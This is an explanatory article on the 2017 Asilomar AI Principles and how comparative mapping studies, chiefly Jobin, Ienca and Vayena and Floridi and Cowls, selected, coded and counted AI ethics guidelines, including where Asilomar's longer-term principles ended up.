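# The Asilomar AI Principles in comparative studies of AI ethics guidelines

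## The Asilomar principles and how guideline sets are compared

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements on how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, drew them up around a conference at Asilomar, California, in early January 2017. Its staff collected a long list of views from existing reports, condensed it into a draft and surveyed the attendees. At the meeting, small groups revised the wording, and a final survey covered every competing version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of participants supported each principle on the final list. The list was public by 31 January, when CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported on the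 conference.

### The text and its three headings

The document contains no definitions and is 646 words long by the count in Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019). Principles 1 to 5, listed under "Research Issues", concern the people who do, fund and oversee research. Under these principles, research should aim for beneficial intelligence rather than "undirected intelligence". Funding for AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, researchers and policy-makers should talk to each other, developers should cooperate and trust one another, and rival teams should not cut corners on safety.

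"Ethics and Values" is the longest part, containing principles 6 to 18. Principle 6 covers safety, 7 and 8 cover the ability to explain failures and judicial decisions, and 9 covers the responsibility of designers and builders. Principles 10 and 11 cover human values, 12 and 13 cover personal data, and 14 and 15 cover the sharing of benefits and wealth. The last three cover human choice over what to delegate to machines (16), the health of civic processes (17) and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons (18).

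Principles 19 to 23 are called the longer-term principles because they make up the section "Longer-term Issues". The division is not strict, since principle 10 applies to "highly autonomous" systems and principle 17 to "highly advanced" ones, and both terms could describe machines that nobody had built in 2017. The tone also differs slightly. Nearly all the principles use "should". Only principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must", and the last two are longer-term principles. The list is not legally binding, so the choice of word has no legal effect, but it may show which points the drafters wanted to stress most.

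### The longer-term principles one by one

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", is a rule about belief. There is no consensus on the matter, so people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". A planner who follows it cannot simply take for granted that AI will stop short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks a human can do. (The term AGI itself appears nowhere in the 23 principles.)

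Even signatories disagreed about this principle. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it, as any scientist would, but that it bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger, and he considered job losses, or a terrorist with an AI system, far more pressing. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that people who work on AI safety should assume that AI will become maximally capable, just as cryptographers assume the worst case by default. The principle is weaker than Yampolskiy's position and gives no dates, so Weld read more into it than it states. He does have a point that it is slanted, because it cautions only against strong assumptions about upper limits and not against a strong assumption that superhuman AI is imminent, although the lack of consensus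 counts against that assumption too.

Under principle 20, "Importance", people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" because it could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The principle does not specify how advanced the AI must be. Kay Firth-Butterfield, another signatory, expected profound change even before AI became "advanced", which would mean that planning should start with ordinary systems.

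Principle 21, "Risks", is the only one of the 23 that mentions existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. It covers all risks from AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and requires efforts to plan for and reduce them that are "commensurate with their expected impact". In decision theory, expected impact usually means severity multiplied by probability. On that reading, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as much as a thousand certain deaths, and even an unlikely extinction would justify great effort. The text does not make clear whether the participants meant this technical sense or just "the impact one expects", and the two readings differ specifically for improbable disasters.

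Principle 22, "Recursive Self-Improvement", covers AI systems that improve their own design, then use the improved design to improve it again. It also covers systems that copy themselves. In the phrase "rapidly increasing quality or quantity", "quality" corresponds to self-improvement and "quantity" to copying. The principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for such systems but does not ban them, and it does not specify who would impose the measures or how rapid is too rapid. Read literally, it applies only to systems "designed to" improve or replicate themselves, so it would not cover a system that began to do so without anyone having planned it.

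The last principle, "Common Good" (23), is the only one that names superintelligence, defined here as AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Under this principle, developers should build it only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This wording implies that developing superintelligence could be legitimate under those conditions. The Future of Life Institute later took a stricter position in its 2025 open letter, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

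### Why scholars began to compare

The Asilomar AI Principles were one of the earlier sets of AI ethics guidelines. A guideline set is a non-binding document that states ethical principles or recommendations for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 of them, 88% from after 2016. They date Asilomar to 30 January 2017, and only twelve of the dated documents they collected are older. The issuers included companies, ministries, professional societies, a federation of unions and a political party. Jobin and colleagues wanted to know whether the issuers agreed, partly because many had a stake in how the world would define ethical AI.

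Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, called the problem "principle proliferation". They argued that most of the guideline sets would be redundant if they were alike, and would confuse people trying to follow them if they differed. The worst outcome, they thought, would be a market in which a company could shop for the principles that suited it. The same worry had already shaped an earlier policy project, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), whose members chose to synthesise existing lists rather than write another.

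Some scholars compared guidelines for reasons other than condensing them into a shorter list. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, considered no single set complete and compared them to find what each could add to the others. Hagendorff was more sceptical and asked whether such documents change what developers do at all, and what they leave out. Scholars looking for common ground have reason to pick broad headings, while those looking for gaps have reason to pick narrow ones.

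### The four steps of a mapping study

A mapping study collects many guideline sets and classifies what they say. The details vary a good deal, but the work has four basic steps.

1. Choose the documents. Researchers may search widely and keep whatever meets their criteria, as Jobin and colleagues did, or pick a few prominent texts, as Floridi and Cowls did with six. Small rules have visible effects. The five-point AI code in a 2018 report of the UK House of Lords is in both of those collections, while Hagendorff excluded the report because it referred to one country only. Researchers also have to decide which part of a long document counts; Jobin and colleagues used only the Lords report's section on the code.

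2. Code the passages. Coding means tagging passages of a text with labels, so that researchers can group and count them. The labels can grow out of the reading, or the researchers can fix a list of words in advance and have a computer look for them. Zeng and colleagues took the second route, with the help of software that finds words of similar meaning.

3. Group the codes under overarching principles. An overarching principle is a broad heading, such as justice, under which a study groups differently worded principles. Jobin and colleagues, for example, filed "equity", "non-bias", "diversity" and "redress" together under justice and fairness. Some headings come from older ethical theory and some from the documents themselves.

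4. Count. The usual unit is the document, so a guideline set with one sentence on privacy adds as much to the total as one with a whole chapter. The bar for a mention differs too. For Zeng and colleagues a single matching word was enough. Hagendorff wanted an explicit discussion of at least a paragraph, except where a document was so short that it consisted of nothing but brief mentions.

Researchers make judgements at every step, including the last. Coding is probably the hardest step for an outsider to check, because published tables tend to list documents and totals rather than the label given to each sentence.

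### Principle 13 as a worked example

Principle 13, "Liberty and Privacy", is a single sentence: the use of AI on personal data "must not unreasonably curtail people's real or perceived liberty". A researcher who has selected Asilomar for a collection of guidelines must next label this sentence. The label could be privacy, because the word is in the title and the subject is personal data. But the sentence protects liberty, so the label could equally be freedom, or the researcher could apply both.

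Principle 12, "Personal Privacy", is next door and clearly about privacy. With only these two principles in view, the possible tallies of passages are:

| Label on principle 13 | Passages on privacy | Passages on freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy only | 2 | 0 |
| Freedom only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

The studies group the privacy and liberty codes differently. Jobin and colleagues treat privacy as an overarching principle and "liberty" as a code under freedom and autonomy. Floridi and Cowls have no heading for privacy and place it under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm. In their scheme, principle 13 falls under non-maleficence if it is coded as privacy and under autonomy if it is coded as liberty. Zeng and colleagues keep a separate topic for privacy but list "freedom" as a keyword under a topic called humanity. Their starting keywords include "privacy" but not "liberty", so before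 the software adds related words, the title of principle 13 produces a match and the sentence below it does not.

The count by documents is less sensitive to how principle 13 is coded than the table might suggest. Asilomar counts as mentioning privacy either way, because principle 12 covers it. It also counts as mentioning freedom if the researcher codes the word "freedoms" in principle 11's list of human ideals. The coding of an ambiguous passage changes a document's score only when no other passage in the document covers the same theme.

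Many guideline sets are shorter than Asilomar, however, and a researcher's rule for such sentences will apply to all of them. Jobin and colleagues counted privacy in 47 of 84 documents and freedom and autonomy in 34. Removing five documents that mention privacy only in phrases like "Liberty and Privacy" would reduce its share from more than half of the collection to exactly half. Nothing suggests that this happened. Jobin and colleagues cite Asilomar as one of two documents that link privacy to freedom, so they evidently noticed both values in the sentence. Hagendorff also marked Asilomar under both privacy protection and human autonomy.

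### The studies in order of date

- November 2018: Floridi and colleagues, six guideline sets, as the basis for policy recommendations to European governments.
- December 2018: Zeng and colleagues, 27 guideline sets, by keyword.
- 2019: Hagendorff, 21 guideline sets, with attention to omissions and practical effect.
- 2019: Jobin and colleagues, 84 guideline sets, with documents added up to 23 April of that year.
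- Summer 2019: Floridi and Cowls, the same six guideline sets as in 2018, with a fuller account of the comparison.
- 2020: Fjeld and colleagues, a mapping under eight themes, of which Hagendorff had cited a 2019 version.
- 2023: Corrêa and colleagues, a review of 200 documents.

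## The 2019 global landscape study: 84 documents and eleven principles

The comparison by Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich's Health Ethics and Policy Lab covers far more documents than any other published up to 2019. They released a preprint first and a revised journal version in September 2019. Both versions cover the same 84 documents and report the same counts, but the journal version adds a passage about Asilomar.

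### How the authors found their documents

Guideline sets are grey literature, meaning documents that appear outside academic publishing, and no single database covered them. Jobin and colleagues therefore carried out a scoping review, a type of review that maps a field too mixed for a conventional literature search. They worked in stages and removed duplicates as they went:

1. They searched four link hubs, which are web pages that collect links on a subject. The hubs yielded 68 records, of which 30 met the criteria and 27 remained after the authors removed duplicates.
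2. They ran six Google searches with phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", logged out and with their browsing history erased so that Google would personalise the results less. The first 30 results of each search added 10 documents.
3. Some of those results were articles about AI principles. Following them up added 3.
4. Results 31 to 200 of each search, another 1,020 links, added 15.
5. Citation chaining, which means checking the texts and reference lists of documents already found for further ones, added 17.
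6. During the analysis the authors kept watching for new publications, and they added 12.

The study covered 84 documents. To qualify, a document had to come from an organisation, deal with AI or something equivalent such as algorithms or machine learning, and express a moral preference for some course of action. The study excluded laws, official standards, academic articles and anything by an individual. It also excluded conference summaries but included the Asilomar principles, presumably because they are a list of principles and not an account of the meeting.

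The documents also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, the languages the authors could read. The collection has no document from a Chinese issuer, and none from an individual African or South American country. The authors acknowledge that language may have skewed the collection towards English results.

Two of the four link hubs were Future of Life Institute pages, one on national AI strategies and one on AI policy resources. The other two belonged to the philosopher Paula Boddington and the roboticist Alan Winfield. The institute had issued one of the 84 documents and also unintentionally helped in the selection of others. The authors found the Asilomar principles through a link hub, but do not record which one.

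This probably made little difference. The four hubs together supplied fewer than a third of the documents, and a search for "AI principles" would very likely have found the Asilomar principles anyway. Given the institute's interests, any bias should also have favoured documents about long-term risk, so the hubs probably don't explain why that subject is absent from the results.

Jobin and colleagues list Asilomar in their table of documents as "AI Principles", issued in the USA. They class the issuer as "mixed crowdsourced, NPO" (non-profit organisation), so Asilomar is one of four documents in a mixed class and is not counted among the seven they credit to non-profits. "Crowdsourced" presumably refers to the surveys of conference participants. The table gives the target audience as unspecified, as it does for twelve other documents. This is fair for the principles as a whole, though some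 name researchers, developers and policy-makers.

### From 3,457 codes to eleven principles

One researcher tagged every relevant passage in the texts using qualitative analysis software, without a fixed list of codes. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles.

Two researchers then grouped the codes into themes and the themes into categories. They took the categories for the ethical principles from the existing ethics literature. They merged two of the thirteen resulting categories with others close in meaning, which left eleven. Finally, they checked the result against the ethics literature and the documents, and adjusted each in light of the other.

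The initial tagging is the weakest step. Jobin and colleagues report that only one researcher did it, though elsewhere in the paper they describe the coding as the independent work of two people. They do not report how often two coders agreed. If the first researcher missed a passage or labelled it too broadly, it would have been difficult to recover later, because the second researcher worked with existing codes.

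Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence, the promotion of good, appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, and trust in 28. The least common were sustainability, in 14, dignity, in 13, and solidarity, in 6.

No principle appeared in every document. "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" describes an "emerging convergence" around the first five, each of which appears in more than half of the documents. Beneficence fell two documents short of that threshold, so the number five depends partly on where the threshold was set. Whether a principle's frequency shows its importance is a separate question.

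"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" also reports that references to preventing harm outnumber references to doing good by about 1.5 to 1. It suggests that this may partly reflect negativity bias, the human tendency to give more weight to bad things than to good ones.

### Four kinds of disagreement under the same headings

Jobin and colleagues also read the passages under each heading and found that the documents differed in how they interpret a principle, the reasons they give for its importance, the issues, fields or people they apply it to, and their proposals for putting it into practice.

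The documents rarely define beneficence, for example, and they differ on who should benefit. Companies tend to mean their customers. Other issuers want AI to benefit "everyone", "humanity", "society", the planet or, in the case of the Montréal Declaration, "all sentient creatures". The study counts all of these views as support for one principle.

Transparency illustrates the other three. Most issuers who give a reason want transparency because it reduces harm and improves AI, but some have legal reasons, some want to build trust and a few connect it with democracy. They want different things disclosed, including source code, the use of data, the limits of a system and investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly propose audits, while companies mostly propose technical solutions. Asilomar's principle 7 is narrow and covers only people's ability to find out why a system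 caused harm. It counts once toward the total of 73, as does a demand for published source code.

Some of the proposed measures also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias, but people who have more control over their own data can withhold it. The documents do not specify which principle should take priority. The authors would like more cooperation between issuers, but not at the expense of cultural and moral pluralism. The convergence therefore means only that most issuers use the same few words, and the authors warn that the underlying disagreements could undermine a global agenda.

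### Where Asilomar appears in the results

Each of the 84 documents has a number in the paper's reference list, so a reader can follow one document through the results. Asilomar is number 53 in the preprint and number 70 in the journal version. In the preprint, Jobin and colleagues cite it for nine points. They do not say which of the 23 principles they mean, but the wording usually makes this clear.

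| Point for which the authors cite Asilomar | Probable origin |
|---|---|
| Transparency reduces harm and improves AI | Principle 7 |
| Misuse through cyberwarfare and hacking | Principle 2 or 9 |
| Cooperation across disciplines and stakeholders | Principle 3, perhaps also 4 and 5 |
| Mitigation of risks | Principle 21 |
| Privacy as a right | Principle 12 |
| Privacy in relation to data protection | Principle 12 |
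| Privacy in relation to freedom | Principle 13 |
| Economic prosperity as a benefit | Principle 15 |
| Benefit for "as many people as possible" | Principle 14 |

The row on misuse is the least certain. Principle 2 lists hacking among its research questions and principle 9 mentions misuse, but no Asilomar principle mentions cyberwarfare.

Asilomar is missing from some of the study's citations where its absence is strange. The study lists "aligning AI with human values" among the strategies for promoting good, citing the AI principles of Smart Dubai, a government agency, and the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document from the engineers' association IEEE. It does not cite Asilomar there, although principle 10, "Value Alignment", is entirely about this.

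Under principle 8, a competent human authority should be able to audit explanations of judicial decisions. The study cites a federation of unions and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, but not Asilomar, when discussing explanations that humans can audit. It also does not cite Asilomar under responsibility, the title of principle 9.

The researchers did not necessarily overlook these principles, since their citations may be examples rather than complete lists. The paper's own totals suggest that many of the lists are incomplete. Under responsibility, for instance, the authors count 60 documents but cite only 28. The table gives the same comparison for all eleven principles in the preprint.

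| Principle | Documents counted | Documents cited in the discussion | Asilomar cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 49 | Yes |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 64 | No |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 53 | Yes |
| Responsibility | 60 | 28 | No |
| Privacy | 47 | 31 | Yes |
| Beneficence | 41 | 27 | Yes |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 26 | No |
| Trust | 28 | 24 | No |
| Sustainability | 14 | 12 | No |
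| Dignity | 13 | 11 | No |
| Solidarity | 6 | 6 | No |

The second column adds up to 444 and the third to 331. If every document cited under a heading also counts towards it, about a quarter of the matches between documents and principles have no citation in the text. On the same assumption, Asilomar counts towards at least four of the eleven principles: transparency, non-maleficence, privacy and beneficence. It does not count towards solidarity, because the text cites all six documents counted there and Asilomar is not among them.

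The citations don't show whether the study counted the Asilomar Principles under its other six principles. Dignity is plausible, since two of its thirteen documents have no citation and Asilomar's principle 11 mentions human dignity. Responsibility is more likely. Justice is less likely, because only four of its 68 documents are missing from the discussion.

The study could treat even a single sentence unevenly. Principle 14 says that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Jobin and colleagues cite Asilomar for the second half of that phrase under beneficence. They list "empowerment" as a code under freedom and autonomy, but do not cite Asilomar for it. They cite the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an alliance founded by technology companies, in both places. The researchers may have coded the word "empower" in Asilomar and left it out of the discussion, or they may not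 have coded it. Readers cannot tell which, because the researchers did not publish their labels for each passage.

### What happened to the longer-term principles

Principles 19 to 23 make up more than a fifth of the Asilomar list, but only one of the nine citations, the one on mitigating risks, seems to come from them. Principle 21 calls for "planning and mitigation efforts" against existential risk. The study uses it to support a more general point, that people should mitigate risk where some damage may be unavoidable. The study cites five other documents for the same point, including a statement on AI in radiology and a World Economic Forum paper on discrimination in machine learning. All of them may well recommend mitigation, but a reader could not guess from this passage that one of the six concerned human extinction.

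About two thirds of the codes concerned something other than the eleven principles. Jobin and colleagues sorted the codes into themes covering what the documents are about, who is involved and how to achieve the aims. They list eight themes under risks: risks in general, malfunction, misuse and dual use (technology that serves both harmless and harmful ends), deception, discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and "arms race". None covers superintelligence or existential risk. The word "superintelligence" does not occur in the paper, and "existential" occurs only in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which helped issue one of the other documents.

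The longer-term principles could still have fit under the study's themes and codes. Principle 21 would fit the general theme of risks, and principle 22, which calls for "strict safety and control measures", would fit the code "safety". "Common good" is both the title of principle 23 and a code under beneficence. Principle 19 is the hardest to place, because it is a rule about what to assume and the researchers were looking for preferences about what to do. Whichever labels the researchers chose, the feature that sets these principles apart from the rest of the list was lost when they grouped the codes.

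The lack of a separate category for existential risk can reasonably be defended. The study looked for ethical principles that the documents share, and existential risk is a type of harm, which a duty to prevent harm covers whatever its severity. If only a few of the 84 documents mention superintelligence, a study of common ground has no obvious reason to single it out.

The defence works for the list of eleven principles, but less well for the discussion of non-maleficence, where Jobin and colleagues describe the types of harm covered in the documents. The main ones are discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily harm. They also mention loss of skills, "radical individualism", damage to infrastructure, and the risk that technology outpaces regulation, although these are less frequent and they trace several of them to a single document. They therefore did not exclude harms for being rare,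 yet they do not mention catastrophe on the scale of principle 21, even though Asilomar was in the collection and explicitly names it.

"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" warns that sustainability and solidarity may be "flying under the radar" of the debate, based on its counts of the documents that mention each. It has no count for existential risk, so it can't show whether the topic is rare or common in the 84 documents.

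The preprint includes "arms race" as a theme but does not discuss it. The journal version adds a sentence about documents that warn against an arms race, citing Asilomar together with Smart Dubai's principles and the OpenAI Charter. This brings the number of points for which it cites Asilomar to ten. The new sentence groups rather different concerns, since Principle 18 is about lethal autonomous weapons, whereas the race in the OpenAI Charter is between developers of AGI. Otherwise, as in the preprint, the journal version cites other documents for value alignment and has nothing on superintelligence.

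One of the codes listed under non-maleficence may also have come from Asilomar. Alongside common words such as "safety", "harm" and "prevention", the list includes "non-subversion", the exact title of Asilomar's principle 17, on civic processes. Jobin and colleagues do not name a source for the code, and another document may have used the same word. But the word is unusual, and the first researcher drew the codes from the texts, so Asilomar is the most likely origin.

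### The 2020 update for the Council of Europe

Ienca and Vayena, two of the study's three authors, extended it a year later in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), a report to the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, was considering binding rules on AI. In December 2020 it published *Towards Regulation of AI Systems* (Ben-Israel, Cerdio and colleagues, 2020), a volume on a possible legal framework, with Ienca and Vayena among the contributors.

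The new collection has 116 documents. It started from four existing lists, one of them from the 2019 study, so the two collections must overlap a good deal. The Future of Life Institute's pages were no longer among the starting points. The researchers also searched the websites of 45 leading AI companies and added Spanish and Dutch to the languages covered, but they excluded intergovernmental and supranational bodies, which had issued eight of the 84 documents in the 2019 study. The collection now includes documents from China, Russia and Mexico, but still none from an individual African or South American country.

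The eleven principles stayed the same, and so, very nearly, did their shares.

| Principle | 2019, share of 84 | 2020, share of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 84% |
| Non-maleficence | 71% | 72% |
| Responsibility | 71% | 68% |
| Privacy | 56% | 64% |
| Beneficence | 49% | 50% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 40% | 41% |
| Trust | 33% | 35% |
| Sustainability | 17% | 17% |
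| Dignity | 15% | 17% |
| Solidarity | 7% | 9% |

Privacy rose the most, and only responsibility fell. This stability is some evidence that the 2019 ranking did not depend on a chance selection of documents. It is not independent confirmation, because of the overlap and because the later authors had helped design the original scheme.

Ienca and Vayena also compared regions using a computer search. They turned the codes of the 2019 study into search patterns, translated them into five other languages and counted a theme as present if a document had at least one match. Documents from Council of Europe member states put more emphasis on solidarity and trust than those from the rest of the world, and less on beneficence and dignity. Privacy and justice varied least. Because a single passing mention counted as much as a recommendation, small regional differences deserve little weight.

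Their check on human rights was stricter. They used a keyword search to look for documents that explicitly recommend promoting human rights or warn against violating them, and found 62 of 116. The share was 58% for issuers in member states and 50% elsewhere. They also drew a distinction about transparency that the earlier study had left implicit. Some documents call for algorithms that experts can understand, while others call for openness from the people who develop and use them, for example about conflicts of interest.

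For the longer-term principles, the most important change was in how the findings were grouped. The 2019 study derived its eleven categories from the coding, whereas in 2020 Ienca and Vayena sorted new passages into those eleven "pre-defined ethical categories" and reported that every ethically relevant code fitted. This offers limited reassurance, because categories as broad as non-maleficence and beneficence can take in almost anything. They then looked for principles that were infrequent or missing, and again named sustainability, dignity and solidarity, all of which were already among the eleven. Their advice to lawmakers used the same categories, treating the five most frequent principles as priority areas for oversight and possible binding rules.

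The report discusses few of the 116 documents by name, does not mention Asilomar in its text, and does not include a list of the documents. Asilomar very probably remained in the collection, as it was on the 2019 list and documents from non-profit issuers were still eligible. The code "non-subversion", which is the title of Asilomar's principle 17, still appears under non-maleficence. Since the authors built their search patterns from the codes, the automated search presumably looked for this term, or its equivalent in other languages, in guidelines from around the world.

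## The five-principle framework: how 47 principles became five

Floridi and Cowls compared six sets of guidelines, far fewer than the 84 that Jobin and colleagues compared, and reduced their 47 principles to five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. More of the 47 came from Asilomar than from any other document, so its longer-term principles had a better chance of shaping the result than they would have had in a much larger collection.

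The framework first appeared in November 2018 in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), as the basis for 20 recommendations to European policy makers. AI4People was a project of Atomium-EISMD, a European institute for science, media and democracy. Floridi chaired its committee of twelve experts and Cowls was the rapporteur. Effy Vayena, another member, also co-wrote the 84-document study, so the people behind the two comparisons overlap. In 2019 Floridi and Cowls published the comparison as a separate article, adding explicit selection criteria and a table of results.

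### Six documents and three criteria

The six documents are the Asilomar principles, the preliminary version of the Montreal Declaration, the General Principles in the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the House of Lords code, the tenets of the Partnership on AI, and the principles in the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the European Commission.

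Floridi and Cowls selected documents by three criteria. A document had to be recent, meaning no more than three years old. It had to concern the impact of AI on society as a whole, which ruled out guidelines for a single industry. It also had to come from an authoritative "multi-stakeholder" organisation with at least national scope, which ruled out companies' own principles.

The criteria explain why these six documents qualified, but the paper doesn't explain why it stops at six, and it describes no search. It also applies the last criterion loosely. The European Group on Ethics had fifteen members, and a parliamentary committee wrote the House of Lords code, so neither body is multi-stakeholder in the way the Partnership on AI is. The paper does acknowledge that all six documents come from global initiatives or western liberal democracies, and it singles out China as a missing perspective.

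They found the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring". Some of it is probably due to drafters reading each other's work, which would make it weaker evidence of agreement than if the documents had been written independently. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies describes Asilomar as "one of the leading initiatives", and parts of its statement closely resemble the Asilomar text. Asilomar's principle 16 is about choosing "how and whether to delegate decisions", and the group wants people to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions". Principle 17 protects the civic processes "on which the health of society depends", and the group wants to improve those "on which our democratic societies depend". The Partnership on AI wants AI technologies to "benefit and empower as many people as possible", which is Asilomar's principle 14 almost word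 for word.

### Rebuilding the count of 47

Neither article breaks the 47 principles down by document. The only guidance is a footnote, also printed in Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People’s Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2019), which says that the authors left out Asilomar's five "Research Issues" and five of the Partnership's eight tenets. The rest of the breakdown can be worked out from the documents themselves.

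| Guideline set | Principles in the document | Principles counted |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | 23 | 18 |
| European Group on Ethics | 9 | 9 |
| Montreal Declaration (preliminary) | 7 | 7 |
| House of Lords code | 5 | 5 |
| IEEE General Principles | 5 | 5 |
| Partnership on AI | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 57 | 47 |

The IEEE figure of five is the total of 47 minus the 42 principles in the other five sets. It fits the text quoted from the IEEE document, which covers five subjects: human rights, well-being, misuse, transparency and accountability.

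Floridi and Cowls used the Montreal text as it stood on 1 May 2018. According to the Montreal Declaration, the preliminary version had seven values and the final one has ten principles. Counting ten from Montreal would have brought the total to 50. The final version also includes solidarity, which Floridi and Cowls describe as unique to the European Group on Ethics.

The later *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, credits AI4People with surveying the nine principles of the European Group on Ethics and 36 others, which makes 45 rather than 47. The expert group does not explain the difference, and 47 fits the documents better.

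Asilomar accounts for 18 of the 47 principles, or 38%, twice as many as the next largest set. Its five longer-term principles alone make up 11%, as much as the whole House of Lords code. The larger count gave Asilomar no extra weight in the result, because the table in the 2019 article only shows whether each document contains each of the framework's five principles. The table has 27 of 30 possible marks, including five for Asilomar and five for the House of Lords code.

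In the same footnote, the authors note that Asilomar has the most principles and "arguably the broadest scope". They set the "Research Issues" aside because these concern the practicalities of AI development in academia and industry. That description fits principle 3, on the link between researchers and policy-makers, better than it fits principle 5. Under principle 5, rival teams should not cut corners on safety, which concerns everyone an unsafe system might harm.

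The exclusion also depended on how the drafters had arranged their text. The European Group on Ethics includes research ethics and "global academic cooperation" in its principle of responsibility, which was kept whole. Asilomar's drafters put similar points in a separate section, which made them easy to remove.

### Four principles from medical ethics

Four of the five headings come from bioethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made them standard in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Floridi and Cowls chose them because they think bioethics is the field of applied ethics most like digital ethics, in that both have to deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments.

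Beneficence means doing good. The authors include human well-being, dignity and the state of the planet.

Non-maleficence, or doing no harm, is separate from beneficence because a company can avoid harming anyone without doing any good, and can do a great deal of good while harming a few people. The main harm the authors discuss is loss of privacy. They also distinguish deliberate misuse from accidental overuse. They find it unclear whether the documents are meant to restrain the developers or the technology ("Frankenstein or his monster"). In the 2018 article they conclude that the principle should cover both, including harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines".

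In medicine, autonomy is the patient's right to decide about treatment. Patients usually lose it involuntarily, through illness, whereas people who use AI willingly hand over some of their decisions. Floridi and Cowls therefore propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people choose which decisions to hand over and can always take them back. Their example is a pilot who switches off the autopilot. The model requires limiting the autonomy of machines as well as protecting that of humans.

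Justice in medicine is mostly about who gets scarce treatments. Floridi and colleagues find three meanings of justice in the AI documents: using AI to correct past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing its benefits, and preventing new harms to social structures such as health insurance.

Jobin and colleagues, who also took their categories from the ethics literature, include all four of these principles among their eleven. The two studies therefore agree partly because they started with the same vocabulary.

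### The argument for explicability

The framework's fifth principle, explicability, combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

Their argument begins with a difficulty in comparing AI with medicine. Doctors treat patients, but with AI it is unclear whether "we" are the doctor or the patient. A small number of people develop a technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else, and often only experts can understand how it works. They also report that all six documents call for some way to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them.

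They then argue that the other four principles depend on this one. People cannot tell whether an AI system does good or harm unless they understand its effects. They cannot sensibly decide whether to delegate a decision unless they know how the system would act in their place. And they cannot secure justice after a serious failure unless they know whom to hold accountable.

The dependence could also be a reason against a fifth principle. If explicability matters because it serves the other four, it looks more like a means than a principle of equal rank. Medical ethics has no separate principle for informed consent, which is a similar requirement. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence describes informed consent as a value that puts autonomy into practice. But consent protects only the person who gives it. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of another organisation's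 AI system may never have been asked, and accountability matters most in such cases. Without a fifth principle, the framework would also have been a poor summary of the field, because it would have had no obvious place for transparency, the most common principle in the study by Jobin and colleagues.

The claim that all six documents support explicability rests on uneven evidence. For the European Group on Ethics, the 2018 paper cites the word "accountability" and the 2019 paper cites "transparency". Both words are in the group's statement, but transparency is part of its principle of autonomy. Neither paper quotes anything from the Montreal Declaration under explicability, although the table marks the principle as present.

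### Where Asilomar ended up

Asilomar has a mark under all five headings. The table shows the words or subjects that the 2019 article takes from Asilomar and the principles they come from.

| Heading | Material from Asilomar | Asilomar principle |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | "common good" | 23 |
| Non-maleficence | AI arms race, recursive self-improvement, "capability caution" | 18, 22, 19 |
| Autonomy | Human choice over what to delegate | 16 |
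| Justice | "shared benefit", "shared prosperity" | 14, 15 |
| Explicability | "transparency" | 7 and 8 |

Principles 12 and 13 presumably also count towards non-maleficence, because five of the six sets include privacy, according to the paper. That leaves seven of the 18 principles with no recognisable mention: 6, 9, 10, 11, 17, 20 and 21. These include value alignment (10) and the principle on existential risk (21).

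Floridi and Cowls write, under beneficence, that Asilomar and the House of Lords both characterise the principle as the "common good". The Asilomar text uses the phrase only once, as the title of principle 23, which is about superintelligence, while the House of Lords code uses it for AI in general. A reader who knew Asilomar only from this passage would think that it did the same. Asilomar does have principles that make general statements about benefit, but Floridi and Cowls placed them under justice.

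This produces an odd result for principle 14. The Partnership's wish that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" is an example of beneficence in both articles, but nearly the same sentence in Asilomar, titled "Shared Benefit", is treated as an example of justice. Either choice is reasonable, but the difference suggests that titles influenced the sorting. It doesn't affect the table, since both documents have marks under both headings.

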